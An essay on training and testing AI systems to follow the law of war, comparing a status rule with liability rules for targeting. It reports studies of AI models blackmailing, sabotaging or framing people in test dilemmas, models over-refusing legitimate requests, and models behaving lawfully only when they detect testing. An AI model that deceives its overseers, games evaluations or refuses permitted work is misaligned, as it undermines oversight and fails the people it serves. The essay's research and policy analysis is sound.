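O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that legal scholars used to imagine law-following computers mostly as the work of programmers who translated a few legal rules into code, because they assumed that computers could not interpret laws written in ordinary language. Leading models can now read and reason about such laws with some reliability, so developers can try to train a model to follow the law directly.

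A filter is still useful alongside training because it can only block attacks. Suppose B's developer trains a model to spare people who are not liable and puts a status filter outside it. An attack must then pass both, as the combined rule requires. If the training goes wrong and the model proposes killing A's weapons engineer at home, the filter should stop it.

### Who would label the cases?

Lawyers could label many of the cases about combatant status, and most would agree about the surrendering machine-gunner, the tank crew asleep in barracks and the civilian caterer. Where they disagree, as the ICRC and the Pentagon do about a rebel group's cook, a developer can choose one authority and label every case according to its position.

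Both rules give the same answer in many of these cases, so those cases would not teach a model which rule to follow. The developer also needs pairs of cases that differ only in whose cause is just. For example, a sentry is found by an invader's drone in one case and by a defender's drone in the other. Under the status rule both cases get the label "may attack", while under a liability rule the labels usually differ. Other details have to vary from pair to pair. If the just army always fights on its own territory, the model may learn to favour whichever army is at home, and would then side with the Khmer Rouge against Vietnam.

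Philosophers would disagree about the liability labels even if the developer gave them every fact. Suppose the developer hires three philosophers to judge four of A's soldiers and uses the majority view as the label. The first thinks a soldier is liable only if he is to blame, the second only if he contributes a lot, and the third if he makes any responsible contribution.

| Soldier in A's army | Blame required | Large contribution required | Any responsible contribution | Majority label |
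|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gunner who knows the invasion is unjust | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Missile gunner whom the government deceived | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Cook who knows the invasion is unjust | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Cook whom the government deceived | Not liable | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |

The majority labels fit the rule that a soldier is liable if he is to blame *or* contributes a lot, but none of the three philosophers accepts that rule. If the developer replaced the most permissive philosopher with one who requires both blame and a large contribution, only the first gunner would still be labeled liable.

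A developer could label every case consistently by applying one theory, such as McMahan's, but no treaty or court supports the choice of theory.

Labellers can judge the deceived gunner only because they read in the description that the government had deceived him. A real system would seldom have this information, so the training set also needs cases with missing facts. Before anyone can label those cases, the developer has to choose a threshold of certainty.

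### What ordinary people's ratings would teach

AI companies also train models on ratings. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If philosophers cannot agree, a developer might ask the public instead.

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans accept the moral equality of combatants. Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019) describes their survey of 750 adults, each of whom read one of five invented news stories about a war between Eastland and Westria:

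1. Eastland invades without provocation, seizes two oil fields and kills 500 soldiers in an assault on a military base.
2. Westria invades first, and Eastland makes an identical assault on a Westrian base in its counter-attack.
3. Eastland is again the aggressor, but its soldiers are unwilling conscripts who do not really believe in the war.
4. Eastland's volunteers fight the unjust war and, after capturing the base, execute unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers.
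5. Eastland's volunteers commit the same massacre in the just war.

When the assault was part of a just war, 62.8 per cent thought the soldiers who carried it out had acted ethically, compared with 22 per cent when the war was unjust. Imprisoning Eastland's soldiers for taking part in the unjust war had 56.9 per cent support, and executing them had 40.6 per cent. Support for executing the conscripts was lower, at 21.8 per cent. Only about 150 people read each story, so sampling error could easily shift any of these figures by eight points, but it cannot plausibly explain the 41-point gap in the ethical judgements.

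Other experiments, described in Just Security's *Do moral judgments of war support the principle of combatant equality*, showed the same pattern. When asked about a soldier who shoots an enemy running away from a firefight, people found the shooting much more defensible if the soldier was on the just side. The same was true of most other acts in the experiments.

Ratings like these would teach a model neither the status rule nor a sound liability rule. In *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), Sagan and Valentino report that 43 per cent of those who read about the massacre in the just war wanted no punishment, compared with 18.5 per cent for the same massacre in the unjust war. Traditionalists and revisionists both condemn killing the children of enemy soldiers, but a model trained on these ratings might learn to excuse it for whichever side it took to be just. A's citizens believe their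 government, so their ratings would teach the model to excuse the invaders too.

Sagan and Valentino conclude that writing revisionist principles into the laws of war would reinforce intuitions that encourage the killing of civilians. This is a good reason not to use public opinion to train a model on a pure liability rule. It is a weaker objection to the combined rule, which forbids attacks on protected civilians whatever the raters think.

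The survey's main questions were also about ethics and punishment, while a targeting rule has to determine whom an enemy may kill. Someone who wants to execute a captured invader is judging desert, not liability, and a model trained on such judgements could learn to kill soldiers as punishment.

Raters might give different labels if they were asked different questions. Walzer's response, *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), accepts that the findings are disturbing but suggests that people might answer differently if a question made them think about reciprocity. Before telling raters which army was theirs, a developer could ask which rule they would want both armies to follow. That would probably bring the ratings closer to the status rule, but mainly because the developer chose a question that favours it.

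Averaging the ratings could also mislead. *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* (2019) points out that views in the survey cluster at the extremes, so an average could represent a moderate position that few people hold. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019) cautions against drawing broad conclusions from the survey. A small sample of Americans is also a weak basis for a system that other countries would use.

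### Do the lessons carry over to new cases?

No training set can cover every situation in a war, so a developer needs the model to apply the rule to cases unlike those it has seen. The most relevant experiments are about other kinds of misconduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

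Researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a training set nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1 per cent.

A different kind of training improved the test score as much with one twenty-eighth of the text in that larger set. It used conversations quite unlike the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had improved the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

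The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude checked each reply against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, and rewrote the reply to fit. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

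This suggests that it may help to train a military model on conversations in which a lieutenant asks whether to shell a field kitchen and the model explains its advice. But Kutasov and colleagues did not test targeting, and hardly anyone disputes that blackmail is wrong. The rewriting step also needs a text clear enough to correct replies against. Additional Protocol I and a military manual would be clear enough for most cases about combatant status, but a statement of liability would first have to specify how much responsibility makes someone liable to attack.

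Anthropic does not expect a written document to cover everything, and *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) describes the aim as "good judgment and sound values that can be applied contextually." Applying a liability rule takes this kind of judgement, because excuses and contributions come in many forms. Under the status rule, a model's judgement could cause trouble if the developer teaches it the wrong reasons for the rule.

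If the developer explains the status rule with Walzer's argument about dangerous soldiers, a model that learns this reason well might conclude that a harmless cook should be spared and that a missile engineer may be killed. The developer would then have taught something close to a liability rule instead of the status rule it intended. It would be safer to teach the practical reasons for a symmetrical public rule, because they support keeping to the categories even when a particular person fits them badly.

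More recent evidence is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at Anthropic, wrote on 3 December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey also wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that some methods carry over better than others. But a developer who trained a model on wars between states could not assume that it would show the same restraint towards guerrillas, or when an officer asked only about fuel.

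Training has generalized better where researchers can measure a failure objectively. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Lawyers could write an answer key for much of the status rule, which would make this approach possible. An answer key for liability would reflect one philosopher's views, and agents could score well by training a model to repeat that philosopher's mistakes.

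### Do present models already favour the law?

Lazar has also helped to test how models respond to bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026), by Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, used 1,290 invented requests for help in evading a rule. Some of the rules were sound. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. Another model classified the answers from 18 model configurations.

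The models failed to help with 75.4 per cent of the requests to evade a rule that did not deserve obedience, either refusing outright or offering sympathy and general information that did not solve the user's problem. They helped with 24.6 per cent of these requests, compared with 4.2 per cent when the rule was sound, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. Dangerous information does not fully explain the refusals, because the models refused 59.6 per cent of the requests that required no such information.

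In 57.5 per cent of the cases with a bad rule, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience, and more than half of the refusals included such reasoning. A model that could explain a moral objection therefore did not always act on it. Similarly, a model might explain McMahan's theory very well and still draft a fire order that the theory forbids.

This habit of refusing could have bad effects in A. If A's conscript cook asked a model how to desert, the model might refuse because desertion is illegal, which would help A keep its army together. The same habit has some value in a targeting system. Killing A's weapons engineer at home would break the law, so a model reluctant to break rules might refuse to plan it even if someone argued convincingly that the engineer was liable.

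The habit does not protect B's cook, however. The law permits A to kill him, so an officer who requests the fire order is not asking the model to help break a rule. To follow the combined rule, a model must refuse unlawful attacks and some lawful ones, but *Blind Refusal* tested only requests to break rules. Its cases were also limited to obvious injustices, and only 47 involved a military command. The results suggest that models from early 2026 tended to obey rules, but not that they had learned the status rule for war.

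Making models more willing to help would not fix this. Grok 4 helped evade bad rules most often, in 58 per cent of cases, but it also helped evade sound ones in about a third. If a developer loosened a military model just as indiscriminately, the model might help conscripts desert but also help officers kill prisoners.

### Law-following AI as a training aim

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to deliberately train AI systems to obey the law, especially systems that governments use. They propose agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". They want the restraint built into the agent because legal immunities often prevent courts from holding officials or the state to account afterwards.

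In A's headquarters, such an agent would refuse to draft an order to kill prisoners but would help shell B's cook. This behavior matches the status rule only if the developer limits the agent to *jus in bello*. A's invasion is illegal, so an agent trained to uphold all of international law might refuse to help with any part of it. An agent trained on A's domestic law might help because A's parliament had approved the war. O'Keefe and colleagues give core parts of constitutional and criminal law as examples of what agents should obey, but A and B may have very different constitutions.

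O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that the law is a more legitimate aim than values chosen by a company. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, replies that laws can lag behind society, reflect the biases of powerful groups and conflict with one another. The argument from legitimacy is still fairly strong for the conduct of war, because most states have ratified Additional Protocol I and no comparable agreement adopts McMahan's theory of liability.

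Hernandez Delgado also asks whether a model should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. A model trained on the letter may find loopholes. For example, an attacker must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and the model could learn to claim that circumstances never permit a warning. To follow the spirit, the model has to work out what a rule is for, which reopens the disputes about values that the law was supposed to avoid. The spirit of the rule protecting civilians might also protect the cook if the rule exists to spare harmless people, but not if it exists to give both armies a clear line.

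The technical objection is that a model may behave lawfully during tests but differently when supervision weakens, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". She finds no technical reason in O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to think that laws are easier to instil than values. She seems right about getting a model to follow a rule reliably, although lawyers can supply more agreed labels than philosophers can. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously describe the technology as "plausibly desirable".

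Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retrain the model to remove its restraint. If A has the weights on its own computers, the original training will protect B's cook only as long as A's government leaves it in place.

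## How could anyone check which rule a system follows?

Suppose B's drone flies over A's field kitchen and does not fire. It may have spared the cook because he is not liable, or its camera may have missed him. An attack is often just as hard to interpret, because both rules permit many of the same attacks. To find out which rule a system follows, a tester has to put it in situations where one rule permits an attack and the other forbids it. The published tests mostly measure something else, whether language models respect the law of war.

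### What existing tests measure

The simplest test is to ask a model for help with something plainly illegal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 such requests, based on the 161 rules in the ICRC's database of customary law. One asks how to disguise soldiers as civilians. Seven of the eight models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and the eighth, Mistral Large, refused 88.8 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of them. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99 per cent but gave a reason less than 8 per cent of the time, and a refusal without a reason reveals little about which rule the model is following.

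*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what models choose when nobody asks them to commit a crime. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from a list of 30 actions. Fifteen were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as a railway station and five on civilian sites such as a hospital. At least one country struck a civilian site in 16.7 per cent of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent of those with Llama 3.1.

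These are rates per crisis, and a crisis could include up to 252 actions. Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes per run. Drinkall also warns that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. The trend is still worrying. Average expected civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian site rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to plan an operation, and other models scored the plan against checklists written by military lawyers.

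| Model | Legal compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

A refusal rate is a poor substitute for a compliance score. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and still complied less. But the figures from Li and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that refusal is "completely decoupled" from compliance. Across the nine models, the two rates have a correlation of about 0.7, largely because the three small models refused least and complied least.

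Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released successors to all of their models in these three tests, and Meta had already replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 4. A newer test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), presented in May, mostly covers older models. It has 519 multiple-choice questions on American military rules, and accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. One question asks when a unit may carry out an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Another asks how an ethics official should respond to a query about an officer's financial disclosure. A model could answer both questions correctly and still plan an unlawful strike.

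None of these four tests switches which side is the aggressor or scores whether a person is liable. Some of the scoring would also count against the combined rule. Johns and colleagues treat any refusal as a failure. In a WARBENCH scenario involving child soldiers, DeepSeek-V3.2 ordered its snipers to fire only at people who manned a weapon and posed an imminent threat. Li and colleagues criticize this order as an artificial delay that would cost lives on the model's own side. They may be right about the tactics, but this scoring would penalize a system for sparing more soldiers than the law requires.

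AI companies' own safety tests don't show which rule a system follows. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) says the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

### Swapping the aggressor

A better test would keep every fact about the battlefield the same and change only which side started the war. For example, suppose one of A's soldiers is launching guided missiles at a military airfield in B. He volunteered after reading accurate reports of how the war began. He is alone, nobody can capture him, and killing him would stop the launches. B's drone has found him.

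In the first version of the case, A invaded B without provocation. In the second, B invaded A without provocation. Under the status rule, the answer is "may attack" both times, because the soldier is an enemy who has not surrendered. Under either liability rule, the answer changes from "may attack" to "must not attack", because he is knowingly helping an unjust invasion in the first version and defending his country in the second. A system that spared him only when A was the invader would be applying the liability rule in reverse.

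A liability rule and a combined rule both change their answer across this pair, so the pair cannot distinguish them. To separate the two rules, we add two more of A's people, a weapons engineer and a conscript cook. The engineer is at home, supports the war, knows how it began and would be hard to replace. The cook joined under threat of prison, and his government told him that B started the war, which is a lie in the first version and true in the second. As before, we assume that capture is impossible and that killing would help to stop an attack.

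| Rule | Missile gunner | Weapons engineer | Conscript cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | May attack in both | Must not attack in either | May attack in both |
| Strict liability | Changes | Changes | Must not attack in either |
| Lenient liability | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Combined, strict threshold | Changes | Must not attack in either | Must not attack in either |
| Combined, lenient threshold | Changes | Must not attack in either | Changes |

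"Changes" means the answer is "may attack" when A is the invader and "must not attack" when B is the invader. No two rows are the same, so if a system answered reliably, its answers would show which of the five rules it followed.

As in training, some pairs should include an invasion with a just cause, or a system could pass by always siding with the country under attack. The tester should also run each pair in two forms, one that includes a verdict on the war and one that only describes how the war began. A system that changes its answer correctly only when given the verdict cannot work out the verdict from the description.

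### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model that overlooks the sentence about who invaded will give the same answer to both cases in a pair and appear to follow the status rule. To check for this, the tester can ask a separate copy of the model who started the war. Asking the same copy beforehand would draw attention to a detail that the test is meant to hide among others. If the separate copy answers incorrectly, the tester can't infer anything about the rule from that pair and should count it separately.

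Language models also change their answers for no good reason, so the tester needs a baseline. This can come from pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the weather. If the answer changes in 4 per cent of those pairs, a change in 5 per cent of the aggressor pairs is probably noise.

A model that refuses every military request will also give the same answer twice. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to trigger refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, even when the question was about lawful conduct. The test therefore needs cases where every rule permits an attack, such as when B's drone finds one of A's soldiers murdering prisoners, because a model that refuses those too is not applying any of the rules.

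A model that refuses to help any invader is harder to rule out. When B is the aggressor, it will spare A's gunner regardless of what he has done. The tester can check for this by making B the invader and having one of A's soldiers start to massacre civilians. A model that follows a liability rule will let B's drone stop the soldier, but one that refuses to help any invader will not.

The test scenarios should also use invented wars. In WARBENCH, the closed models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, even though Li and colleagues had removed the names, while no model refused those from the post-Soviet region. If a model recognizes the real war behind a scenario, swapping the aggressor would contradict what it learned in training, and it might answer based on the history instead of the scenario.

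A model may also detect that it is being tested, and Hernandez Delgado proposes a legal benchmark designed to detect "performative compliance". To disguise the aggressor swap, the tester could run the two versions in separate sessions, place the key fact in a long intelligence file, and make the fire order one of many tasks. If the model behaves differently in this disguised test than in an obvious one, the obvious test is unreliable. Matching behavior is weaker evidence that the obvious test is reliable, because the model may have detected both tests.

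Finally, the score should depend on what a model does with the case, whatever it writes about the law. In the scenario with the child soldiers, rebels held a building beside a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that its plan protected the hospital by sparing the building from tank fire. But the plan also called for snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, and Li and colleagues report that some of those vehicles stood in the courtyard next to the hospital.

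### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a system passes every trial. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of getting no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence. When *e* is small, the answer is:

*e* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below |
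|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 136 | 2.2% |
| 322 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perfect score on 322 requests supports a failure rate below about 0.9 per cent for requests of that kind. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 trials without an error. A single error in those trials would raise the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent.

Whether 0.1 per cent is good enough depends on how often the army uses the system. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. If a system made one decision per target, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean about 13 wrongful attacks.

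The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily break this assumption. If a tester rewrites ten situations 300 times each, there are 3,000 trials but only ten situations, and the system could still fail every time in an eleventh. The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three thousand trials without a failure in open desert by day are almost no evidence of how the system would perform in a town at dusk. If the tester spreads the trials evenly over ten kinds of terrain and light, each kind gets 300, which supports an upper limit of only 1 per cent on the failure rate for that kind. In war, the enemy will also look for the conditions in which the system fails and try to create them.

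The system tested must also be the one the army uses. Engineers often compress a model to fit on a small computer by storing each of its numbers with fewer bits. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama 3.2 3B from 16 bits to 4, its legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Thousands of trials on the full model would not have revealed this drop. Repeating the trials after each change is cheap for a language model that answers written cases, but very expensive for a drone that has to fly.

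### Who has the answer key?

For the status half of the test, much of the answer key already exists or is easy to make.

| Question | Possible source of the right answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person belong to the armed forces? | Enlistment records, prisoner lists | Few records exist for armed groups |
| Is the person surrendering? | Video of actors | Frightened soldiers may behave differently |
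| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Lawyers applying a shared checklist | They disagree about close cases |
| Is the war just? | The tester's decision, in an invented war | Real wars have no agreed answer |
| Is the person responsible enough to be liable? | The tester's description, or interviews with prisoners | Prisoners have reasons to lie, and philosophers disagree about the threshold |

Li and colleagues had five models judge 27 scenarios that human experts had also judged. On average, the models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the lawyers' checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. Even 88.9 per cent is too low to certify a very small error rate, because a judge that misses a whole class of violations will report trials that contain them as clean. The aggressor swap partly avoids this problem because the tester can compare two short outputs.

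Philosophers could also write a checklist for liability, but they would first have to choose one theory of it. A system could then pass thousands of invented cases that specify who was deceived and who was coerced. Passing would show that the system applies the chosen theory correctly to facts it is given, but not that it can find those facts on a battlefield.

After B strikes a depot, investigators can often check the system's judgment of status by establishing whether the dead man was a soldier. They will have much more trouble finding out what he believed about the war. B could instead interview soldiers it later captures. Suppose its system had given each of 1,000 captured soldiers a 60 per cent chance of being responsible enough to be liable. If interviewers judged about 600 of them responsible enough, the estimates would at least be well calibrated. But prisoners may exaggerate the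 threats they faced, the law allows them to refuse such questions, and soldiers who surrender may have been more reluctant to fight than those who do not.

The verdict on the war is even harder to check, because the war tests it only once, however many strikes B makes.

### Legal reviews before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and does not have to publish it. A reviewer who ran the aggressor swap could reject a pure liability system, because it would permit an attack on A's engineer at home. But the reviewer would have no legal reason to reject a system that follows the status rule and lacks the combined rule's extra restraint, since neither rule permits an unlawful attack.

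The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Its main rules for autonomous weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 edition requires realistic testing, hardware and software checks, and a legal review. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

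Those requirements may already have changed. The presidential order NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, allowed 90 days for an update, and that period ended on 3 September. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the order also requires a review every year after that. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Secretary Hegseth to express concern about a rapid rewrite and to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new edition compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

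The rewritten directive also has to specify which systems it covers. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller change, tightening the definitions of the existing categories. If the rules cover only the drone that fires, the program that put A's cook on the target list could be exempt from the strictest tests.

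Shoker and Dorsey argue that testing the software alone is not enough, because a model that does well on written questions may do badly when officers have seconds to judge each of its answers. They want states to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement, including the officers and the pace of work, can comply with the law. Testers could extend the aggressor swap to the officers by giving one group the software's recommendations with A as the invader, giving another group the same recommendations with B as the invader, and comparing which strikes each group approves.

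Such tests need staff, and Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from roughly 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says an AI assistant developed there cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey reply that faster checks are not necessarily better.

### What an enemy can check

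B's reviewers can examine their own system, but A's soldiers can only observe what it does. If B's drone shoots a man with his hands up, A may have a video that proves a breach of the status rule or at least a serious error. But if the drone passes over a conscript without firing, A cannot tell whether it classified him as not liable, failed to detect him or was conserving ammunition.

A cannot run the aggressor swap either, because it observes only one war and cannot change who started it. At best, A could compare losses among its conscripts and volunteers. If B's drones killed far fewer conscripts in similar positions, A might suspect a liability rule. But the two groups would seldom be in similar positions, since an army is likely to put its volunteers where the fighting is worst.

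B could open its software to A's inspectors, but that would show A how to evade the drones. Neutral inspectors could run the tests and keep the details secret. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, which would change if anyone altered the code. This would prove what was on the drones they examined, but B could still load different software that night, or keep the software and change the list of enemies or the verdict on the war that it uses.

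Even perfect inspection might not reassure A that B follows a liability rule. If inspectors confirmed that B's drones attack only liable people, A's deceived soldiers would expect the drones to spare them. When the drones fired on them, the soldiers would conclude that B had broken the rule.
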